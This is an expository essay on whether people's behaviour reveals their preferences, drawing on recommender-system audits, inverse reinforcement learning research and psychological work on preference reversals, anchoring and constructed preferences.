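Behaviour can misrepresent other mental states besides preferences, such as expertise. Developers who want software to read X-rays usually train it on radiologists' diagnoses, because they rarely have an independent record of what was wrong with each patient. They want the software to learn the radiologists' expertise, but a tired radiologist's diagnoses do not always reflect hers. Kleinberg et al. cite research suggesting that errors may be up to 25 per cent more common at the end of a shift than at the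 beginning. Software trained on those diagnoses will learn some of the errors, and if the developers test it on further diagnoses from equally tired radiologists, reproducing the errors will raise its score. The developers could try to correct for fatigue if they knew how long each radiologist had been working, but as far as Kleinberg et al. know, such datasets typically do not include this.

"The Inversion Problem" suggests that cases where a system must infer what people want from what they do may be much more common than cases where predicting behaviour is enough, because the researchers struggled to think of examples of the second kind. This is weak evidence, since people looking for biases tend to find them, and predicting behaviour works well for the milk in the paper's own pantry example. Experiments are needed to measure how much harm systems do in practice by treating behaviour as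 if it showed what people want.

### What the audits of Facebook and Twitter found

People on Facebook scroll through friends' posts quickly, but think a little before adding a friend. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, start from research showing that snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than slow ones. If so, an algorithm trained on quick behaviour should be more biased than one trained on considered behaviour, even when the users are the same.

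The researchers first tested this in the laboratory, with recommendations of movie reviews. Participants favoured their own group, especially those randomly assigned to choose in a hurry. The researchers then trained one recommender on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, the recommender trained on rushed choices was more biased, and its bias was even easier to detect than the participants' own.

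Agan and colleagues next audited two Facebook algorithms: News Feed, which ranked posts by a user's existing friends, and People You May Know, which ranked potential new friends. In the United States, News Feed was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends, even after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the content. They found no detectable bias in People You May Know. When asked how much they would like to see particular posts, users seemed to value posts by friends of either group equally. News Feed had learned from users' behaviour, but it gave them something different from what they said they wanted.

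The researchers also found bias between Hindus and Muslims in India, but accounts of its direction differ, though they could both be true. Agan and colleagues report in their abstract that Muslims saw fewer posts by Hindu friends, while *The Inversion Problem* describes Hindus' feeds ranking Muslim friends' posts lower.

The two Facebook algorithms differ in what they rank (posts or people) as well as in how carefully people use them, so comparing them could not by itself show that haste caused the bias. The laboratory experiment makes that explanation more plausible, because the researchers assigned the time pressure at random. People may also understate their prejudices in a survey, so automatic behaviour may not explain all of the gap between what they said and what they did.

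Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that shows the newest tweets first. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The ranking algorithm amplified emotionally charged tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side, and users said this content made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected. This fits the earlier example of the cyclists and the heron, where a provocative post rose to the top because the platform predicted it would get replies.

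The result concerns only political tweets, so it doesn't show that users dislike what the algorithm gives them in general. But it makes it harder to treat engagement as evidence of preference. If ranking by engagement reliably found the political tweets people wanted, they should have preferred those tweets to the ones in a chronological feed, which is about as simple as a feed can be.

In a more drastic test, Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Morewedge and colleagues report that these users said their well-being had improved, and that they used Facebook 22 per cent less afterwards than before. They infer that part of the earlier use was habit. That seems reasonable, since someone who had been using Facebook as much as she wanted would have had no obvious reason to cut down once she could return. But she might have found something better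 to do in the meantime, in which case her earlier preferences could have been sound given what she knew. The experiment supports the claim that people use Facebook somewhat more than they would on reflection, but most of the use came back, so it would be a stretch to say that they don't want it.

### Asking a few people and applying the answers to many

If behaviour misleads and few people will answer questions, a platform could survey a small sample of users and use their answers to interpret everyone else's behaviour. It might ask some users whether a video was worth their time, train a model to predict their answers from the video and how they watched it, and use the predictions to rank videos for users it never asked. Kleinberg et al. illustrate this with the pantry. If a survey found that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes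 have fewer regrets, the pantry could respond differently to an empty bag in each household without asking either.

This method assumes that the sample resembles everybody else and that the link between people's characteristics and their regrets stays stable. Some 50-year-olds will have no regrets and will be restricted by their pantry for no good reason. The method may also require sensitive data. Kleinberg et al. suggest correcting the bias in News Feed by having Facebook collect the race or religion of the friend who posted, which many users would not want a platform to hold.

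Survey answers also contain errors. According to Morewedge and colleagues, decades of research show that people can report a preference, such as "those nachos are better", but often cannot explain how they reached it. Surveys should therefore be more accurate when they ask people to judge particular items than when they ask them to describe their tastes. Even then, people may give the answer they would like to be true. Morewedge and colleagues conclude that stated preferences should supplement behaviour and not replace it.

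Milli and colleagues explored what would happen if Twitter ranked tweets by users' stated preferences. Users would see fewer angry, partisan and hostile tweets, but potentially more that agreed with what they already thought. This is an improvement if the problem was anger, but it may be no improvement if the aim was to give people what they would want with full information. A well-informed person might want to hear more from the other side than they ask for.

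A platform can also compare different kinds of behaviour. Clicking on an article is more automatic than reading it to the end, so a headline that attracts many clicks but few complete readings probably makes the article sound better than it is. Kleinberg et al. propose looking for such gaps and giving more weight to the less automatic behaviour. But effort isn't a perfect guide. Writing a furious reply takes more effort than liking a photograph, so a platform that rewarded effort for its own sake would favour posts that make people angry.

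Another possible correction is to ask people about their choices later. Recommenders learn from what people choose in the moment, but Morewedge and colleagues point out that people may judge the same choice differently beforehand or afterwards. A platform could ask the next morning whether last night's session was time well spent, and give less weight to sessions that people don't endorse. This would distinguish the two eight-item sessions in the model above, since the user would presumably endorse the one worth 8 far more warmly than the one worth 2. But hindsight can also be wrong. Someone who is tired at work may regret an evening she was right to enjoy, and someone who has sat through a long, dull film may talk herself into having liked it.

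### Recommending something that most people won't like

Recommenders can also miss what people want because they never offer it. Kleinberg et al. note that people tend to explore too little, so their past choices understate how much they like variety. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) propose a remedy that needs no surveys, which is to show everyone a mix of popular and niche items at first and see who takes the niche ones.

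In their model, the platform recommends two items at a time and the user picks one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 on average to every user. Niche items are worth a lot to a few users and have negative value for the rest, averaging zero across all users. Suppose that one user in ten is a fan, who values niche items at 9, while everyone else values them at −1. Individual items vary randomly around these values. The model's formulas give the following results for a single visit.

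| | Two popular items | One popular and one niche item |
|---|---|---|
| Fans (1 in 10) | pick something 84% of the time; utility 1.86 | nearly 100%; utility 9.00 |
| Everyone else | 84%; utility 1.86 | 76%; utility 1.41 |
| Average | 84%; utility 1.86 | 78%; utility 2.17 |

The mixture lowers engagement and raises utility. A fan's utility grows nearly fivefold, but her engagement can rise only from 84 to 100 per cent, because a click counts the same however much she loves the item. A platform that optimises for clicks would therefore stick with the popular items and never discover who the fans are.

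Over many visits, the platform can learn from people's choices and return to popular items for those who keep ignoring the niche ones. Besbes and colleagues calculate the effects on engagement and utility when fans of niche items are extremely rare. If the platform considers only the current visit, engagement falls by 10.6 per cent and utility rises by 29.3 per cent. If it gives each visit 99 per cent of the weight of the one before, engagement falls by only 0.12 per cent, because the learning period is short compared with the time that follows, and utility rises by 53.4 per cent.

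Much of that gain comes from assuming that fans are more enthusiastic the rarer they are, which keeps the average at zero. If only one user in a hundred is a fan, a niche item is worth 99 to her, while a popular one is still worth 1. Few tastes in films or music can be so extreme, so an actual service probably wouldn't gain 53 per cent. Besbes and colleagues did still find substantial gains in simulations that used a different spread of tastes and didn't assume that the platform knows the spread.

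The proposal also solves a different problem from the one at the party. Users in this model always pick the option that is best for them, so the platform errs only by offering too little and by ignoring how strongly people feel. If a niche item were something people cannot stop watching and later regret, the method would count their repeated choices as enthusiasm and supply more of it. It would work well for the listener, though, because the service could include one jazz playlist among the dance tracks with little loss and find out whether she meant what she said.

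### When clicks are good evidence

Clicks are most likely to match what a person wants on reflection when her immediate impulse doesn't conflict with her later judgement. An automated pantry can safely reorder milk because its owner feels no such conflict about milk. Doritos and posts that provoke outrage require more caution because impulse and judgement may conflict.

Choices also tell us more about what people want when they are made with care, as the contrast between Facebook's two algorithms suggests. By the same reasoning, opening an app tells us more than letting the next video start, and paying for something usually tells us more than looking at it. But Kleinberg et al. acknowledge that automatic choices can be better than deliberate ones when the situation is predictable and the person has had plenty of practice. For example, someone who has bought the same coffee for ten years may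 choose well without thinking about it.

A user's click shows what she wants only if she also knew about the alternatives and their presentation didn't determine her choice. In the Netflix model, recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that she watches it. People similarly click more on search results near the top of the page, even when better ones are further down. Search engines can correct for this because eye-tracking studies have measured how people read the page. Defaults also affect choices. Morewedge and colleagues describe employees who save more for retirement when the money comes automatically out of future raises than when it comes out of present income. An algorithm trained on data from the first arrangement would infer a stronger preference for saving than one trained on data from the second.

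Even under good conditions, a service that needs to know how strongly people want an item has to ask them or look at what they will give up for it, such as money or effort spent searching, because clicks alone don't show this.

By these standards, a year of dance tracks that played one after another while a listener cooked is weak evidence of what she wants. If she passed over the dance playlist one evening, searched for a jazz record, and returned to that record the next day, those few actions would be better evidence than the whole year of plays.

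## Can preferences be recovered from mistaken choices?

If a listener asks a music service for jazz but plays dance tracks, some of her plays might be mistakes. With an accurate model of how she makes mistakes, the service could correct for them and work out what she wants. Researchers in machine learning and economics have both tried this and run into much the same problem.

### Working backwards from behaviour

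*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from a record of behaviour and an assumption about how people choose, and searches for the reward function that best explains the record. Suppose a driver regularly takes a 25-minute route around a town instead of a 20-minute route through it. If she knows both routes and picks the one she prefers, avoiding the town is worth at least five minutes to her. If she has never heard of the shorter route, her driving doesn't show that she would spend extra time to avoid the town.

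Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare inverse reinforcement learning with a branch of economics that estimates preferences from sequences of choices. Both fields assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs, apart from some randomness. Where this is roughly true, inverse reinforcement learning can work on a very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a model of travellers' preferences, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

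The randomness often enters through the choice formula used to train chatbots, with one number added:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rA − rB)))

Here β is the person's choice sensitivity. Someone with a high β nearly always picks the option with the higher reward, someone with a β of zero picks at random, and someone with a negative β tends to pick the one with the lower reward.

Suppose the listener sees a dance playlist and a jazz playlist side by side on many evenings and picks dance 73 per cent of the time. At least three explanations fit these choices.

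| How she chooses | β | Reward of dance minus reward of jazz | Predicted chance of dance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually picks what she wants | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Does so less reliably | 0.5 | 2 | 73% |
| Tends to choose against her own interest | −1 | −1 | 73% |

Her choices only show that β times the gap is about 1. To get the gap itself, we have to assume a value for β, which we can't infer from her choices. In the third row, she wants jazz, as she says, but keeps picking the wrong playlist.

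More choices of the same kind would not help. Suppose she also picks jazz over folk 73 per cent of the time. Dance is then 2 points above folk under the first explanation and 2 points below it under the third, but both predict that she will pick dance over folk 88 per cent of the time.

The difference between the first two rows is less serious, because dance comes out on top in both. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that misjudging how noisy a person is only rescales her inferred reward. The error still matters when a service compares people. If a careful listener and a careless one both pick dance 73 per cent of the time, the choice matters twice as much to the careless one, but a service that assumes a β of 1 for everybody will treat them alike.

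### Why simplicity does not settle it

The third explanation looks perverse, and it is tempting to reject it in favour of the simplest account that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that simplicity can't do this job. They split a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is whatever turns R into behaviour, biases included. They also assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so that no further observation could help. Many pairs of p and R still produce her behaviour, including some absurd ones:

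- She wants nothing at all, and her planner simply outputs whatever she does.
- She is perfectly rational, and the only thing she wants is to do exactly what she does.
- She always does the worst thing she can, and she hates everything she does.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. If a pair fits, running p on R gives the person's behaviour, so the pair cannot be much simpler than that behaviour. Each absurd pair needs only a description of the behaviour and a few more lines of code, so in any reasonable programming language the absurd pairs are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

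The reversed explanation remains possible for a similar reason. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the true account of the listener produces an account that predicts the same behaviour and is barely longer. But a service that acted on the reversed account would aim for the opposite of what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones because it would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each choice. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that participants disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some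 changed their minds after hearing an argument. Someone might yet refute this part of the case by finding a short and sensible theory of human error, but the reversed version of that theory would be just as short.

An observer therefore has to make assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and hold that nobody can deduce them from observation alone. A system that only observes people therefore won't learn what they want, however much it observes. The result doesn't rule out knowing what someone wants, since people make these assumptions about one another all the time and often agree.

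### A stance taken in order to help

Armstrong later drew a stronger conclusion in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019). He argues that "she prefers jazz" is an interpretation that someone adopts for a purpose, not a fact about the listener. We take this *preference stance* to work out what a person wants so that we can help her get it. He contrasts it with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we treat something, such as a program that plays Go, as a rational agent because that helps us predict it.

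An observer can predict people's behaviour accurately and still be bad at inferring their preferences. Armstrong imagines an AI that predicts human behaviour perfectly and concludes that people are fully rational. He writes that it "would not be wrong". The AI would correctly predict every bet a gambler makes, but it would also conclude that each bet was exactly what he wanted.

We seem to predict people better when we assume they want things and have certain weaknesses. Armstrong argues that this kind of prediction is easy for us because evolution has equipped us to understand others by treating them as similar to ourselves. For an AI without that equipment, some other way of predicting people might be simpler.

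His view is most convincing for an observer who can already predict everything. Real observers can't, and a reward function can help them predict behaviour in situations that nobody has seen. Rawat and Rust describe economists who wanted to know what would happen if Denmark cut its very high tax on new cars. The tax had varied little in the past, so they estimated what car owners value and simulated the change. They found that a lower tax on cars with a higher one on petrol could make most Danes better off. A reversed model, in which people dislike the cars they buy and choose badly, would have predicted the same sales but the opposite effect on welfare. Inferring preferences can therefore improve a prediction, but an accurate prediction can't show whether the inferred preferences are correct or reversed.

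### How much harm a wrong assumption does

A designer's assumption about how people choose is much more likely to be nearly right than to be as wrong as the idea that people always choose against their own interest, which hardly anyone believes. So we need to know how much a small error in the assumption can distort the inferred preferences.

Some of the observer's errors are fairly harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an observer who assumes noisy rationality will still identify what is best for a person, as long as she does the best thing more often than anything else. The observer is guaranteed to get the rest of her ranking right only if their sole mistake is about β. Suppose a listener likes jazz most, then dance, then folk, but picks them 50, 20 and 30 per cent of the time because folk is at the top of the screen. The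 observer will correctly rank jazz first but put folk above dance. An observer who assumes that people never make mistakes has no guarantee of identifying even the best option.

Errors about how heavily a person discounts the future can be much worse. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate showed that even a slight error of this kind can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the real one. This can happen because rewards at different times can cancel out.

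Suppose the listener gives a reward tomorrow 0.9 times the weight of the same reward tonight, and that dance is really worth 1 to her and jazz 0. An observer assumes a weight of 0.91 and infers that dance is worth 1, while jazz is worth 910 tonight and −1,000 tomorrow. Jazz then comes to 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0, so this reward function fits her choices perfectly. If someone later corrects the weight to 0.9 without inferring the rewards again, jazz comes to 910 − 900 = 10, and the system will rank it above dance.

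*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even a correct model of how someone chooses does not determine such cancelling terms. A designer could exclude this particular answer by ruling out very large rewards. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help, but the designer then has to be sure that the person's real reward is still among them.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too constructed cases in which a tiny error about a person's behaviour leads to a huge error in the reward, but they consider these unlikely in practice, because the person's biases have to affect exactly the actions that the observer happened to record. Under a condition on how choices respond to rewards, they proved that the expected error in the reward is at most proportional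 to the error in the model of the person. (They also give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.)

Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The computer had to infer the pad's position from how people flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a computer that modelled them as expert pilots would infer the wrong position. As the researchers made the computer's model of the players more realistic, its estimate steadily improved.

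This is encouraging, but the computer had to infer only one number within a known range, which ruled out enormous rewards that cancel each other out. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. The two sets of results are compatible, because small errors in assumptions about people may do little damage when a designer already knows roughly what those people are trying to do, but a great deal when almost any reward is possible.

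Misunderstanding people's mistakes may be a bigger obstacle to inferring their preferences than the mistakes themselves. In simulations by Chan, Critch and Dragan, reported in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming noisy rationality made the inferred reward far less accurate than the irrationality did. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead, so she walked to a nearby reward without seeing a better one further off. An observer who assumed she had seen both inferred that the nearby reward was nearly as good. If the observer knows what kind of mistake a person makes, those mistakes can reveal more about her goals than perfect choices would.

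Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, allowed for limited foresight in real people. They used records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated motorway. The standard method assumes that people plan all the way ahead, whereas theirs lets how far ahead they plan vary from moment to moment. The share of actions it predicted correctly rose from 55 to 65 per cent for the pedestrians and from 63 to 72 per cent for the drivers. The inferred reward, however, stayed consistent with the standard method's, so the better account of planning did not much change the account of what people wanted.

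People also change how they choose as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning, whereas earlier methods assumed that a person's way of choosing was fixed. The listener may still be learning about jazz, and her first few picks could be poor simply because she doesn't know the records.

None of these methods detects when its assumption is false. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the calculation still produces a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's own.

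### The rational self inside

Economists face the same problem when they look for policies that satisfy people's preferences, because people's choices often depend on things that seem irrelevant. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, people chose a snack to be delivered at a fixed time a week later. Those who were hungrier when they chose were more likely to pick something filling and unhealthy, although their hunger then had no obvious bearing on what they would want in a week.

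A common response is to treat such choices as errors and look for the preference underneath, an approach Hausman calls *preference purification*. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler discuss a cafeteria director who knows that the way she displays food affects what customers take. They want her to make customers better off by the customers' own judgement, and they describe a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, information and self-control, and unlimited ability to think. What people would choose under those conditions is close to what we have called a considered preference. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, purification assumes a particular planner and subtracts its errors.

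Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, doubts that purification, which subtracts mistakes from people's choices, would leave a complete set of preferences. He, Infante and Lecouteux had earlier argued that purification pictures each person as a rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. The inner agent can rank any two options whatever the context, but nobody has explained how it reasons. Rules such as transitivity restrict which preferences a person can consistently hold together, but they don't explain how she arrives at them. She may also reason correctly and still have no view about how to rank some pairs of options, so her choice between them could change with the context without any error.

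Sugden then looked for a mental process that might correspond to the inner agent. Someone choosing between a Mars bar and an apple has to weigh several features, and hunger draws her attention to the ones on which the Mars bar does better. To call that a distortion, we would need to know how much attention each feature deserves. Giving every feature equal attention won't work, because the result depends on how we count them. If the apple is better for her health and her weight, for example, we could count that as one feature or two.

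He finds the same gap in an economic model by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, in which shoppers give extra weight to whichever feature stands out. Suppose a shopper rates a French wine 9 and an Austrian wine 6. In a supermarket they cost $20 and $10. The French wine is twice the price but only one and a half times as good, so price stands out, and she may buy the Austrian. In a restaurant they cost $50 and $40. The French wine costs only a quarter more, so quality stands out, and she may order the French. The model includes "rational" preferences that salience is supposed to distort. But its explanation of the shift in her attention uses only the prices and qualities, and would be the same whichever wine she rationally preferred.

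A psychological model by Busemeyer and Townsend treats deliberation as attention moving between possible outcomes until one option is far enough ahead. Sugden imagines Jane deciding whether to buy or rent a house. She spends 60 per cent of her time thinking about rising property prices and 40 per cent about falling ones. The model can predict what she is likely to do from these shares, but Sugden sees no reason why they should determine what she ought to do.

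Sugden's examples make a good case that psychologists can explain such choices without a hidden ranking, but they don't show that people never make mistakes. Someone with a nut allergy who picks a snack without knowing it contains nuts has made a mistake by her own standards. We can say so without assuming an inner rational agent, because she would put the snack back if she read the label. Sugden's objection is strongest in cases like hunger, where the person isn't missing any facts and only the weight she gives each feature changes.

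### Asking, and watching people who know more

Designers and economists can look for evidence beyond the original choices, and the simplest source is what people say. Skalse and Abate suggest combining inverse reinforcement learning with other kinds of data. If the listener says she wants jazz, that is evidence for the third row of the table. Her answer is also behaviour, so we have to assume that she usually means what she says and knows what she wants, but that is easier to accept than a complete theory of how she picks playlists. Questions about amounts are riskier because, according to Sugden, when interviewers begin by asking whether people would pay a certain sum, their final answers shift towards that sum.

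We can also watch people choose under better conditions, such as when they are rested or have more time. This relies on choices people actually make instead of those of an imaginary rational self. It can be hard to decide which conditions are better, though. Asking the snack-chooser after lunch keeps hunger from influencing her, but if the snack will arrive late in the afternoon, when she is usually hungry, she may better predict what she will want if she chooses while hungry.

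A third kind of evidence is what people do once they are better informed. A claim about what someone really wants should predict what she would do in quite different circumstances, such as with new information or different expectations about other people. We could call this *conditional revealed preference*. Someone may use a social network every day only because her friends do, and would leave at once if they agreed to move. Her daily visits reveal a preference for staying while they stay, but to learn what she thinks of the network itself, we would need to know what she would do if they moved. A service can often give people a little more information and see what they do.

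Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which one choice fits two opposite preferences equally well. Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one possible hand of his could beat hers. She calls his bet. She may want to win the money and have worked out that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want him to win, and his confident manner has convinced her that he has the better cards.

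Suppose we show Alice that Bob's cards are weak. If she wants the money, she will still call, and if she wants him to win, she will fold. Her choice now distinguishes between two ordinary explanations that her original choice could not. It doesn't rule out that Alice wants Bob to win but always acts against her own aims, since she would then call both times. To reject that explanation, we still need to assume that people who know the facts tend to act to get what they want.

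That modest assumption is enough to identify many mistakes, including choosing the snack with nuts in it, but it won't always produce a ranking. If someone picks the Mars bar whenever she is hungry and the apple whenever she is full, and stands by each choice when reminded of the other, she may have no single preference between them to recover.

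## Are preferences formed by the asking and the recommending?

Many psychologists think cases like the Mars bar and the apple, where there may be no single preference to recover, are common. They think people often work out what they prefer only when they have to answer a question or make a choice, and that the way the question is put affects the result. Preferences formed this way are called *constructed preferences*.

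Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* quotes Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, who compare three views of preference to three baseball umpires. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, which represents the view that a preference already exists, like a body temperature, and people report it with some error. The second calls them as they are, which represents the view that people know their preferences as they know the multiplication table. The third says pitches are nothing until he calls them, which represents the view that people create a preference by answering. Tversky and Thaler thought the third view fitted the research best.

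If listeners already have preferences but report them imperfectly, a music service could cope by measuring more carefully. But if preferences are formed when people are asked, then asking a listener about jazz and showing them two playlists might produce different preferences, neither of them mistaken. The service's recommendations might also help create the tastes it is trying to measure.

### The same two bets, ranked in opposite orders

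Theories of rational choice assume *procedure invariance*, which means that equivalent ways of asking about a preference should produce the same ranking. If a gambler would rather have one bet than another, she should also ask a higher price for it. In 1968 Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people paid most attention to the chances of winning and losing when they chose between bets, but to the amounts of money when they put a price on a bet.

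Slovic and Lichtenstein realised they could design pairs of bets to exploit this, and tried some on gamblers at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. In one typical pair, with chips worth 25 cents each, both bets had the same average result.

| | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bet | 11/12 chance of 12 chips | 1/12 chance of 24 chips | 11 − 2 = 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12 chance of 79 chips | 10/12 chance of 5 chips | 13.17 − 4.17 = 9 chips |

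Each gambler chose between a likely bet and a long shot, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but they put the higher price on the long shot about 88 per cent of the time. Of those who had chosen the likely bet, 87 per cent still asked more for the long shot, a pattern psychologists call a *preference reversal*.

This reversal can cost people money. Suppose a gambler prefers the likely bet but values it at 8 chips and the long shot at 12, and will buy or sell at those prices. The experimenter sells her the long shot for 12 chips, swaps it for the likely bet, and buys that back for 8. She has lost 4 chips without playing either bet. Slovic and Lichtenstein found that some people stuck to their answers and could be taken through this cycle repeatedly, like the stamp collector in the money pump.

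Economists had reason to hope that the result was an accident of the method. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, describe their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic, they drew up thirteen possible objections, including that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They offered better incentives, let people say they were indifferent, checked whether people were naming high prices as a bargaining tactic, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals remained. Other economists then raised the stakes, or put the cash on a desk in front of participants, and still found many reversals.

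Two explanations are possible. Write H for the likely bet, L for the long shot, and C(H) and C(L) for the prices a person puts on them. If each price is worth exactly as much to her as the bet, then

C(H) ~ H ≻ L ~ C(L),

where ~ means that she is indifferent and ≻ that she strictly prefers the first. But C(L) is the larger sum of money, and she prefers more money to less. So either her preferences are intransitive, or at least one price doesn't match what the bet is worth to her when she chooses.

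In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) tested whether reversals come from intransitive preferences or from a mismatch between pricing and choosing. Between 40 and 50 per cent of responses were reversals, as usual, but only a tenth of those came from intransitive preferences. The rest came from the mismatch. In nearly two-thirds of the reversals, people priced the long shot so high that they would have chosen that sum over the bet.

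Tversky and colleagues argue that people give more weight to a prize in dollars when they also have to answer in dollars. If so, reversals should be rarer when the prizes aren't cash, such as a week's pass to the local cinemas or a dinner for two. In a related experiment with such prizes, they fell from 41 to 24 per cent. The explanation also applies to choices that don't involve gambles. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, people chose the earlier payment 74 per cent of the time but put a higher price on the later one 75 per cent of the time.

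These experiments don't show that choosing reveals the true preference and pricing distorts it. So when users' choices, ratings and payments rank things differently, a company can't assume that one ranking is the true preference and the others are noisy measurements of it.

### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report the experiment with social security numbers mentioned earlier. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students wrote down whether they would buy it at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay for it. A random draw determined whether each student would have to buy something based on these answers, so the students had a reason to take them seriously.

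Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 for the keyboard on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 per cent of students valued the keyboard more than a trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one. They seemed to know which item in each pair they liked more, but not how much either was worth to them.

Ariely and colleagues suggest how both could be true. Suppose a student would consider anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for the ordinary wine, and her number ends in 25. She is asked whether she would pay $25, and for some reason she says yes. To be consistent, she must then value the ordinary wine at $25 or more, and the better one higher still. If she had said no, she might have priced both wines lower, but she would still have priced the better one higher.

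Her answers would pass economists' tests for consistency. As Ariely and colleagues point out, someone who remembers all her past choices and tries to be consistent with them will never violate transitivity, even if the first choice was arbitrary. We can therefore use the axioms of revealed preference to test whether a person's choices fit a ranking, but not whether she had that ranking before she began choosing.

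The students might have been unsure how good the products were, so a second experiment used something participants could try first. In it, 132 people, mostly students, listened to an unpleasant 30-second tone. Some had to say whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. All then named the smallest payment they would accept for hearing it again for various lengths of time. Those asked about 50 cents first wanted 60 cents on average, and those asked about 10 cents first wanted 40 cents.

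People may sometimes not know whether they should pay for an experience or be paid for it. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec) reports three studies in which people had no settled view of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

Later research suggests that anchors usually have a smaller effect than they did in the keyboard experiment, where each average came from only about 11 students. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the anchoring procedure with common goods and found very weak effects, according to the abstract Collins quotes in *Replicating anchoring effects*. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes the results for preferences as inconsistent, whereas anchoring is robust in the classic tasks where people estimate facts.

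In *Anchoring in economics*, Maniadis reports a meta-analysis of 53 studies that found a moderate anchoring effect overall, smaller than in the early studies. Using real money made no clear difference. The effect was larger when the anchor wasn't random, but those results are weaker evidence of arbitrary preferences, because a number someone chose may contain information about what a thing is worth. The findings seem to show that irrelevant numbers can change the prices people put on things, but not that they typically triple them.

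People can also defend a preference they never expressed. In the *choice blindness* experiments of psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, participants looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Many didn't notice the switch and explained a choice they hadn't made. This is good evidence that people can make up reasons afterwards, but weaker evidence that they had no preference to begin with, because someone who slightly preferred one face may have trusted the experimenter to hand over the right picture.

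### Preferences as memory

Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, argue that people construct their preferences from what they remember. To decide between CDs, a person asks herself what she likes and dislikes about each one, usually without noticing, and her preference depends on what comes to mind.

The order of these questions matters because remembering one thing can temporarily block another. Weber and Johnson give the example of someone who has moved house and has almost recalled her new phone number. A customer service agent then reads out the old number, and she can no longer recall the new one. In the same way, thinking of a CD's good points first can make its bad points harder to recall.

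The task influences whether people consider merits or faults first. Someone choosing a CD to keep looks for merits first, while someone choosing one to discard starts with faults. Likewise, the seller of a house starts with its attractions and the buyer with its drawbacks, which may be one reason sellers ask for more than buyers will pay. If Weber and Johnson are right, a music service could get different answers depending on whether it asks listeners which playlist to add or which to remove.

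Surroundings also affect what comes to mind. A supermarket sold more French wine when it played French music and more German wine when it played German music, though most shoppers denied that the music had influenced them. In another experiment, a background of clouds on the first page of an online furniture shop made visitors think of comfort, and they were more likely to choose a comfortable, expensive couch over a cheaper, less comfortable one.

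According to Weber and Johnson, anchors work similarly. A high number brings to mind reasons for a high price, and a low number brings to mind reasons for a low one. This explains how an anchor could shift a person's price even if she doesn't believe her social security number is relevant.

Recalling something also changes the memory of it. In research that Weber and Johnson describe, asking people once whether they intended to buy a personal computer increased purchases by about a third over the following months. A company that used such a survey to measure demand would also increase it.

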